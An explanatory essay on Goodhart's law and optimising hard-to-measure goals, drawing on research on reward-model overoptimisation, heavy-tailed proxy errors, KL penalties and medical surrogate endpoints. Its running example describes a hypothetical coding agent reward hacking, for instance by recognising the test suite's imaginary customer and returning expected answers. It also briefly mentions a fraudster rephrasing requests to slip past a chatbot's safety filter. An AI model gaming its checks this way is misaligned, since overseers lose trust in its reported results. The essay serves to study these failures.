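# Optimising Objectives That Are Hard to Measure

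## Goals without a clean measure

Automated optimisation means letting a program improve something by generating many candidates and keeping the ones that score well. Examples include machine-learning training, coding agents (language models that write and run code on their own), search programs, and A/B tests (in which companies show two versions of a web page to different visitors). Some objectives are easy to score. A route planner, for example, can minimise kilometres. It is harder to score a good user experience, code that stays easy to change, reliable behaviour on new cases, or safety. For these objectives, the program has to work towards a number that stands in for what people want, and a literature that began in social science and economics describes what then tends to go wrong.

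### An overnight run

Suppose an engineer sets a coding agent to work overnight on the source code of a company's booking website. The agent tries 600 changes. After each one, it runs the site's automated tests, times how fast the pages load, and combines the results into a score. It keeps the change if the score has risen and discards it otherwise. By morning, it has kept 40 changes.

The *goal*, or true objective, is what the company wants, which is a site that customers like, that engineers can keep modifying, that handles bookings nobody has tried yet and that never leaks card details. A goal exists whether or not anyone can measure it. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the agent optimises in place of the goal. The engineer might also ask two senior colleagues to spend an hour on each surviving change. Their verdict would be a *gold measure*, which takes more effort to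 obtain than the score but is more trusted, so it is useful for checking the score. It is still not the goal, because reviewers overlook things and cannot foresee next year's work. The *optimiser* is the agent together with its keep-or-discard rule. *Optimisation pressure* is the strength of the selection. Picking the best of 600 candidates applies more pressure than picking the best of six.

Some of the 40 changes probably improve the site. But one might speed up the pages by storing them for so long that customers see yesterday's prices, and another might detect the imaginary customer used in the tests and return the answer the tests expect. This is usually called *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way that does not serve the goal. If the engineer leaves the agent running for a week, and the score rises while the site stops improving or gets worse, this is called *overoptimisation*.

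### Why nobody scores the goal itself

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that anyone steering a complex system faces three limits, which make imperfect proxies hard to avoid. First, many goals can't be observed directly with reasonable effort. Second, a perfect proxy would have to anticipate every consequence of every possible action. Third, choosing consistently between any two options in effect requires placing them all on one scale, however many considerations are involved. The overnight run illustrates the third limit, because every change is either kept or not. John and colleagues concede that some goals do not fit on a single scale.

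The four goals of the booking site meet these limits in different places.

User experience is subjective, and some of its effects are delayed. The server records only where a customer clicked, not whether she found the page pleasant or maddening, and she may decide to book elsewhere months later. In a commentary on John and colleagues, Claire Robertson and three co-authors describe how much people's behaviour can differ from their preferences. Social media companies treat attention as evidence of what people want to see, but people attend first to threats, so optimising for attention promotes false, negative or hostile posts that the same people say they dislike.

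Code is maintainable if the next engineer can change it easily and without breaking it, and the evidence comes when she tries. Until then, people measure what they can. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) observes that it is easier to measure how many lines a programmer writes than to judge how well the code performs. He adds that when the real outcome comes too late to measure, its relation to the intermediate measures may be unknown. His main example is education, where schools can measure grades and graduation rates now, but their pupils' working lives and citizenship emerge decades later.

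Generalisation is how well a model performs on cases outside its data, so it can only be estimated from the cases that someone happened to collect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples along with the pattern behind them, as an instance of the same general problem. Performance on those examples is a proxy for the goal, which is performance on all other cases.

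Safety is hard to measure partly because failures can be rare. If a fault leaks a customer's card details once in 100,000 sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, but a site with a million sessions a month will leak details about ten times a month. Attackers also adapt, and a failure rate from last month's traffic reflects attackers who had not yet seen the new defence.

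Manheim points out that the people who set a goal may want incompatible things, or may not have worked out what they want. In either case, no metric can match what all of them want, even with better instruments.

### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

The American social scientist Donald Campbell, writing about schools and public programmes, argued that the more heavily decisions rest on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Test scores may be a useful measure of a school under ordinary teaching, but when they become the purpose of the teaching, they lose that value and damage the teaching.

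Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made his remark in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. An observed statistical regularity, he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version that most people know is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a short reference entry for researchers, gives the place as page 308.)

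Campbell may have described Goodhart's law before Goodhart did. Manheim thinks so, based on work by Jeff Rodamar. The usual citation for Campbell dates from 1979, four years after Goodhart's paper, so the case for Campbell rests on earlier formulations, which go back to 1969. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say only that Campbell's law "arguably" has precedence.

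Campbell was concerned with people who exploit a metric because their interests depend on it, whereas Goodhart described an inference that stops working when the rules change. The difference matters for a coding agent because it can ruin a metric without the motives Campbell attributed to officials and teachers.

### Four variants

Since neither man laid out a formal theory, "Goodhart's law" came to cover several distinct failures. To sort them, Manheim and Garrabrant start from a regulator who cannot see the goal *G* and so admits only states of the world in which a proxy *M* reaches some threshold. They list four ways the relationship between *M* and *G* can break down.

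Noise alone is enough to cause *regressional* Goodhart. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, then selecting for a high proxy selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky errors, and the winner will on average be worse than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In user experience, if 200 page designs are each rated by 30 testers, the top-rated design probably owes some of its lead to a generous group of testers. The essay suggests that this variant is the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can be used to work out how far to discount a noisy high score, while Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. These claims are compatible, because the discount corrects the estimate of how good the winner is but cannot recover what the proxy failed to record, so a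 better design may still have lost. The size of the gap depends on how often very large errors occur, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses this to distinguish a weak form of the law from a strong one.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the proxy was a simplification that fit only the ordinary range, as a straight line fits the gentle part of a curve. Sometimes the world itself behaves differently beyond some point. The instrument can also change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than those it was designed for. In software maintenance, shorter functions are usually easier to read, but an agent told to minimise function length might chop a program into thousands of two-line fragments that nobody can follow. *Embedded Agency* likens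 extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to foresee because the change comes abruptly as optimisation is scaled up.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a regulator acts on the system, rather than only choosing among existing states, and the action breaks the link between proxy and goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it as a non-causal relationship between the two, so that intervening on one may not change the other. The most direct example is a teacher who changes the grades. In generalisation, a developer who adds a benchmark's own questions to the training data raises the benchmark score but does little or nothing to improve the model's answers to new questions.

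The boundary of this category is less clear than its name suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of language models that optimise against an automatic grader, gives answer length as an example. Long answers may tend to be good because informative writers have more to say. A grader that has learned to favour length will then score long answers highly even when they are no better. The study classifies this as causal Goodhart but expects it to look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, merely selecting answers for length would count as regressional or extremal, and only deliberately padding them would count as causal.

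*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. That agent may learn which metric the regulator uses and game it, as when a fraudster learns which words trigger a chatbot's safety filter and rephrases his request to avoid them. The regulator may also create the problem by rewarding people according to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story that the British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The 2022 scaling study excluded adversarial Goodhart on the grounds that its models were too weak to manipulate their grader, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

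The variants often occur together. For example, at least two are present when an agent searches far outside the range of ordinary code, finds a bug in a test suite and exploits it.

### One mechanism or several

John and colleagues make the bolder claim that Goodhart's law, Campbell's law, the cobra effect and a dozen related ideas in other fields all describe a single phenomenon, which they name proxy failure. They open with the example of Hanoi in 1902, where French officials, fearing plague, paid for dead rats and later for rats' tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats appeared in the streets, and some people began to farm rats.

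On their account, pressure towards failure arises whenever two conditions hold. First, feedback on the proxy must have consequences for whatever produces it, through payment, reinforcement or selection. Second, the system must be complex enough that some ways of increasing the proxy do not advance the goal. These are often easier than the ways that do, so a search for more of the proxy tends to find them. Nobody has to intend this, because random variation and selection will eventually produce the same result. The account covers firms whose employees chase performance indicators, addictive drugs that act on the brain's dopamine signal (treated here as a proxy for value), and animals whose courtship displays grow beyond what indicates health. The pressure does not guarantee failure, and other forces can hold it in check, such as the bankruptcy of firms that reward the wrong indicator for too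 long.

The article supports this with many examples, and the resemblance between them is hard to dismiss, but it is a theoretical synthesis. According to the article, nobody has yet rigorously tested the supposed link between a system's complexity and its liability to fail. Its discussion of machine learning relies largely on other people's work, including the four variants. It cites these as a more detailed classification of how optimisation drifts towards bad regions, so referring to both "one mechanism" and "four mechanisms" is less contradictory than it sounds.

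The most relevant objection among the journal's twenty commentaries comes from Jakob Kapeller and three co-authors. Proxies can also fail without a feedback loop, because they overlap too little with the goal. They argue that profit would be a poor measure of how well scientific publishers perform even if no one had ever tried to increase it, because margins of 20 to 40 per cent owe much to public subsidy, copyright and the unpaid labour of researchers.

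In their reply, John and colleagues accept the point and distinguish *open* proxy failure, where the proxy was poor from the start, from *closed* proxy failure, where optimisation made it worse. Their single mechanism explains only the closed kind, so their claim to unity is narrower than the article's title suggests. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds can need opposite remedies. A page-speed score that leaves out mobile phones is an open failure, and raising it further may still help customers. Once the agent has learned to recognise the imaginary customer in the tests, the failure is closed, and optimising the test score further makes things worse.

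Two other commentators, Peter Nonacs and Tuomas Pernu, ask whose goal has failed. Nonacs notes that a peahen who prefers large tails may have less healthy sons, but those sons attract more mates and give her more grandchildren, which is what natural selection favours. John and colleagues answer that proxy failure exists only relative to a stated goal and a stated regulator. Likewise, a platform that wants advertising revenue has not failed at its own goal when engagement rises and users are unhappy. Robertson and colleagues admit that their proposed remedies depend on companies putting users first.

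### Four devices

People who have to optimise such goals rely mainly on four methods, and each should catch different failures in the overnight run.

The first step is to choose the proxy carefully, which is the main defence against a measure that was poor from the start. Medical researchers have long had to make this choice with surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. A team can also track several metrics with different weaknesses, so that a change that improves page speed by showing old prices should increase customer complaints. Checking results on a *holdout*, which is data the agent has not seen, catches changes that fit only the tests it could see, such as the change that recognises the imaginary customer.

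None of these helps much with a fault that appears once in 100,000 sessions, or only when somebody looks for it. To find such faults, the team needs adversarial search, in which people or programs hunt for inputs that break the site and tricks that inflate the score. Manheim recommends an easy form of this that he calls pre-gaming, which means imagining how someone would cheat on a metric before adopting it.

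## Why a proxy fails as it is optimised

Whether optimising a proxy helps or harms the goal depends largely on how large the proxy's errors can get and whether they are related to the goal. If the errors are unrelated to the goal and rarely very large, the score becomes more misleading as selection gets stronger, but the goal keeps improving.

### Independent errors of ordinary size

Suppose the booking company's agent produces 1,000 page designs, each with a true value *G* that nobody can see. The score is *M* = *G* + *E*, where *E* is an error independent of *G*. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The company picks the design with the highest score.

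The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.58. *G* and *E* have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score. About 2.29 of it is therefore the winner's expected true value, and the other 2.29 is luck.

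With only ten designs, the winner would score 2.18 on average and be worth 1.09. Going from ten designs to 1,000 more than doubles both the winner's true value and the gap between its score and that value. The company would do better if it could see *G*, since the best of 1,000 designs is worth 3.24 on average. But when it can see only the scores, the top-scoring design is still its best choice.

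If the error has a different variance, the winner's expected true value is its score multiplied by Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*E*)). A noisier proxy makes this fraction smaller but never negative. Regressional Goodhart can therefore make the expected gain smaller than the score, but it cannot make the booking site worse on average.

### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if very large errors are more common. If the true value lies between 0 and 1, a perfect design (1) needs an error of at least 9 to score at least 10, and a worthless one (0) needs an error of at least 10.

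With standard normal errors, the perfect design is about 15,000 times more likely to reach the threshold of 10, because an error of 10 is that much rarer than an error of 9. With exponential errors averaging 1, whose frequency falls by the same proportion for each extra unit of size, it is only 2.7 times more likely, and the ratio is the same at a threshold of 1,000. Power-law errors become rare even more slowly. If the chance of an error exceeding *x* shrinks as *x* to the power −2.5, the perfect design is 30 per cent more likely to reach a threshold of 10 and less than 3 per cent more likely to reach 100. At very high thresholds, the winner under power-law errors is almost a random design that happened to get a huge error.

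In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang prove that, for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, if errors in the score are exponentially distributed, harder selection beyond a certain point raises the score but not the goal. This is their weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law, the goal rises as selection gets harder, then drops sharply, and eventually returns to the average it would have had without selection. This is the strong form, in which the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top candidates.

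El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results suggest that a high correlation with a more trusted measure, a common defence of a proxy, is weak evidence that the proxy will remain useful under selection. How selective one can be also depends on the tail of the proxy's errors. For heavy-tailed errors, their rule of thumb is to avoid selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. That limit is the top 48 per cent for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, their formula implies that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains useful until selection reaches about one candidate in 50 billion.

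The tail of the goal's distribution also matters. If outstanding designs are more common than very large errors in the proxy, most of the highest scores belong to outstanding designs, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection becomes stricter.

All of this assumes that the errors are independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop that assumption and construct a case in which optimising the proxy makes the goal worse without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. This happens because the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, so the highest scores come from them.

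El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose user comes to prefer whatever she has been shown, an effect the measure underestimates. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, but the version with the highest measured score scored only 986 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice, but it does show how a user-experience metric can correlate strongly with the goal and still give its highest score to a terrible design.

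### Measuring optimisation pressure

Training has no list of candidates to count, so researchers often measure its optimisation pressure by how far it has moved a model's behaviour from the starting point. If the original model gives answer *x* with probability *Q*(*x*), and the optimised model gives it with probability *P*(*x*), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)],

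summed over all possible answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model favours answers that it used to give rarely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Restricting a model to answers that it previously gave one time in 1,000, for example, amounts to ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

The simplest optimiser to analyse is best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence has an exact formula. Let *u* be the share of all possible answers that a given answer outscores, which is evenly spread between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The best of *n* draws has density *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹ instead. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

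KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The first term is the value we would expect if the answer were always in the top 1/*n*. The second term, which is at most one nat, corrects for the times when the best of *n* draws is not in the top 1/*n*.

In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever scored well, could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-*n* takes about 60,000 samples (e¹¹), because ln *n* has to be about 11. Reaching 20 nats would take 1.3 billion. The figures for the page designs with normal errors are as follows.

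| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 6.04 | 3.02 |

Best-of-*n* is therefore a weak optimiser in this sense, but it can still be effective. OpenAI's web-browsing model WebGPT did better with best-of-64, which has a KL divergence of about 3 nats from the original model, than with reinforcement learning.

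### Why penalising KL divergence may not help

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to score highly on the reward model. Because the reward model is a proxy, developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the language model's KL divergence from its starting version, which keeps its answers similar to those the reward model learned from.

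*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this safeguard can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that one of the original model's answers scores above *t* is *t* to the power −2.5. A model that gives answers scoring above 1,000 one time in 100, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by more than 10 while diverging from the original by about 0.12 nats. Giving answers that score above a million one time in 100,000 also raises the average by more than 10, but with a divergence of only about 0.0002 nats. By making the high-scoring answers rarer and more extreme, the optimiser can reach any average reward with almost no divergence. If the extreme scores come from errors, performance on the goal hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

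This trick does not work with an exponential tail because answers scoring above 1,000 were so improbable to begin with that giving them one time in 100 would require a KL divergence of about 9.9 nats.

The theorem establishes that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that in practice the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and using an attack algorithm to search for texts with extreme scores. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The best text the attack found was so improbable that using it one time in 100 would have raised the divergence by over 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. A better search might find more extreme texts,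 since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of the length they tested.

They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty lets the goal rise without limit. Earlier experiments had found that reward models are not safe to optimise, although this proof and the paper's tests together would suggest that they are.

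### The 2022 experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how performance on the goal changes as a language model is optimised against a reward model. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained earlier on human choices, replaced them as the gold measure. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers set aside a tenth of these and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

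The gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that two simple curves fit the results:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimisation and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at about seven times the KL divergence of its peak. The researchers don't trust the second formula very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

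*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* chose its best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results of a later run up to *n* = 60,000, and successful forecasts like this are rare in this literature.

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same at every size while β shrank smoothly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance, and beyond that the improvement followed no simple formula. The size of the language model being optimised made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

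Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to produce the same gains and the same damage. A KL limit in nats that suits one method may therefore be wrong for another. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors cannot explain why the gold score fell, because with such errors the score would have kept rising with the proxy. They mainly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation produces answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. Kwa and colleagues found light tails and suspect that the errors depend on the goal, so that whatever makes the reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse. These explanations are compatible, and neither group tested them directly.

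Kwa and colleagues give a simple example of how dependence between the goal and the error can do this. Suppose the goal is normally distributed and only middling candidates, with true values between −1 and 1, have any error, which is normal with mean zero. At high enough thresholds, almost every candidate that qualifies is a middling one with a large positive error, because excellent candidates are rarer. They state that the expected true value then tends to 0. It should tend to 1, the top of the middling range, but in either case it stops growing.

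The experiment's main weakness is that its gold measure was a reward model, which could not detect answers that merely look good to people. The proxies also had the same architecture as the gold model, so they may have shared some of its mistakes. If they did, the experiment understates the problem.

### What later experiments changed

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but the survey reports that each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues had predicted similar diminishing returns. In their formula, splitting a run into *k* rounds adds an amount proportional to ln *k* to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from 10 to 20. The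 survey also cites a claim that a rise and then a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-*n*. This cannot be true of every proxy, because the goal never falls when the errors are independent and normal.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study the effect of the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clear formula. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. This formula fit their results with an *R*² between 97 and 99 per cent.

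The formula comes from two limits, and the lower one applies. First, *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and contain no information about any others. The most anyone can learn from them is which of those answers is best, and the best of 2*M* normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of *M*. Second, *K* nats of divergence can raise a normally distributed goal by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations.

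The KL allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase. This is more practical guidance than the earlier experiment offered, but the proof assumes that the true values of different answers are independent and normally distributed. It also gives only an upper limit on how much the goal can gain, and does not predict how far the goal will fall if optimisation continues.

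People usually choose reward models by comparing their accuracy on a fixed set of labelled pairs, but the more accurate reward model doesn't always train the better model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested language models as judges of short stories and used them to train other models to write. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately trained the better writers, as rated by a larger judge used as the gold standard.

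A less accurate judge can train a better writer. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 83 per cent of a fixed set of story pairs. The writer it trained peaked at 803 on the Elo scale, which is calculated from head-to-head wins as in chess, and then fell to 501. Before its specialised training, the same judge was only 60 per cent accurate. The writer it trained at that stage had a lower peak but was rated 542 at the same final step. Larger judges generally helped, which agrees with the 2022 findings.

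This does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The ratings come from a single gold judge, which matched Reddit users' votes on 79 per cent of human-written stories and might be less reliable on stories from an optimised model. A smaller follow-up by Raychev and colleagues, using a different gold judge, was inconclusive. Still, accuracy on ordinary answers is measured before optimisation, and there is no particular reason to expect it to predict what happens afterwards.

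### What the score leaves out

So far, we have treated the proxy as the goal plus an error. A proxy can also leave out part of the goal, and there is a more general reason to expect trouble when it does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features, all of which contribute to the goal. The proxy includes only some of them. Every feature uses some of a limited supply of resources, and each has a lowest possible value.

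"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if an optimiser settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. Suppose the booking agent's score counts page speed but not how readable the code is. If the code is still at all readable, the agent could give up a little readability and spend the time saved on speed. That would raise the score, so the score was not yet at its maximum. The score can therefore reach its maximum only when there is no readability left to give up.

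The argument requires that the features compete for the same resources. If readable code also happened to be faster, the agent would have no reason to sacrifice readability. The argument holds even without random errors, heavy tails or an optimiser that intends harm.

Minimising the missing features does not necessarily lower true utility, since the included ones have improved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called Compactness. Roughly, for any level of true utility, moving far enough in any direction either takes utility below that level or exceeds the budget. (In mathematical terms, the set of states within the budget and at or above that level is closed and bounded, ignoring the features' minimum values.) Under this condition, true utility can end up arbitrarily low if some missing feature can fall far enough.

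Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, an article forthcoming in a philosophy journal, argues that Compactness is the wrong condition. His main example has two features, *x* and *y*, neither of which can go below 0. True utility is *x* + *y*, and the budget requires that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. If the proxy is *x* alone, maximising it pushes *y* to 0 and *x* to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. This is a loss of about 1.75 when starting from (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but a small gain when starting from (2, 2), where it is 4.

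Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak a condition to distinguish them. The optimiser that starts at (2, 2) does no harm only because *y* cannot fall below 0. If *y* could fall to −1, the run would end with a true utility of about 3.29, lower than at the start.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by mapping *x* + *y* into the range between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function. The ranking of states stays the same, and maximising *x* leads to the same lopsided outcome, but Compactness no longer holds.

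He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in the best feasible states, at least one missing feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best outcome. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, requires that some missing feature is above its minimum at the starting point, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they were. In the example, Minimal Balance holds throughout, but Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and not at (2, 2), which matches the outcomes from those two starting points.

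Neth's conditions also require fewer assumptions about value. Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others, so people can use it without believing that the quality of a website or a life can be expressed as an exact number.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem guarantees that a feature will reach its minimum, and the condition is that this would be worse than the present, so little is left to argue. But this makes it a useful practical test. The booking company can ask whether the score omits anything whose complete loss no improvement in the score could make up for. Card security clearly qualifies, and readability probably does too if the company expects to keep changing the site for years.

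The example also shows how to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. Maximising *x* instead of true utility yields about 2.4 fewer units of utility than the best affordable state, a difference Neth calls the *ideal proxy loss*. The company should measure and maximise the true goal if doing so would use up less utility than that.

### When the goal starts to fall

These theorems mostly describe the limit that optimisation approaches, but real optimisers stop well short of it. The result about missing features assumes nothing about the optimiser's path, so it doesn't show how soon the damage begins. Neth acknowledges this limitation.

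The route matters even in his small example. An optimiser that starts at (2, 2) and uses up the spare budget first will reach (4, 2), where true utility is 6. After that, it can raise *x* only by lowering *y*, and true utility falls to 4.25. Someone who compared only the start and the end would see a modest improvement and miss the much better state in between.

The heavy-tail results have a similar gap. El-Mhamdi and Hoang examine two cases with power-law errors and the same noise-to-signal ratio of 1 to 256. Trouble begins when the company selects roughly the top 1 in 256 if the goal is bounded, but only at about the top 1 in 4 million if the goal also has a power-law tail. To know which case applies, the company would need to know how often extreme values occur, and an ordinary sample contains very few of them.

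Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation. Their premise seems too strong as a universal claim, because Gao and colleagues successfully predicted results at 10 nats from results at 6. But to do so they needed a gold measure that could score any number of answers with almost no effort, and earlier runs of the same kind to fit the curve to. The booking company has two senior engineers with an hour to spare for each change. Unless they review some of the changes while the agent is still running, the company has no data to estimate when the site will start getting worse.

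## Choosing a proxy, with user experience as the case

Two senior engineers can judge a change to the code in an hour, but judging its effect on customers can take months. The booking company needs a signal it can read within days or weeks. Clicks, saved hotels, time on the site and star ratings may all correlate with later loyalty, but correlation alone is a poor reason to choose one. The agent will change the site, so the company needs to know whether changes that raise the signal also raise loyalty.

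### Across customers and across changes

Suppose half of the company's customers travel often. Each saves ten hotels a month to a list of favourites and makes four bookings a year. The other half travel occasionally, and each saves two hotels a month and makes one booking a year. The number of hotels a customer saves then predicts their bookings perfectly, and each extra hotel saved per month is associated with (4 − 1)/(10 − 2), or 0.375, extra bookings a year.

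The agent now enlarges the save button, and every customer saves four more hotels a month. Bookings stay the same, because they depend on how often people travel, which the button does not affect. Anyone relying on the correlation would have expected 1.5 more bookings per customer. On the new site, frequent travellers save 14 hotels and occasional travellers save six, so the correlation across customers is still perfect, and data from the new site alone would not reveal the problem.

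To see the problem, the company has to compare changes instead of customers. Suppose it has tried four.

| Change to the site | Effect on saved hotels a month | Effect on bookings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger save button | +4 | 0 |
| Pop-up asking people to save hotels | +3 | −0.1 |
| Better search results | +1 | +0.3 |
| Fees hidden until checkout | 0 | −0.2 |

Across these four changes, the correlation between the two effects is zero. If the company could make only one change and chose the one that most increased saved hotels, it would pick the bigger button and gain no bookings. If it could make two, it would also add the pop-up and lose bookings.

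### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A medical trial that waits to see who survives can take years, so many trials use a surrogate endpoint such as tumour size instead. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. If *W* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome, he formalised this as

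P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment she received tells us nothing more about her outcome.

Saved hotels fail this criterion because the same number of saves indicates fewer bookings on the new site than on the old one. This happens because travel habits influence both saves and bookings, even though the button has no effect of its own on bookings. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) notes more generally that a surrogate may violate Prentice's criterion even when the treatment affects the outcome only through that surrogate, if some unmeasured factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome.

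The best-known failure of a surrogate concerns irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would save lives. It recruited people who had had a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and a drug suppressed the extra beats in about three-quarters of them. Only these patients were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo in the main comparison.

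The trial stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 per cent). Arrhythmia, the cause of death that doctors had hoped to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) puts one-year survival at 90 per cent on the drugs and 95 per cent on placebo.

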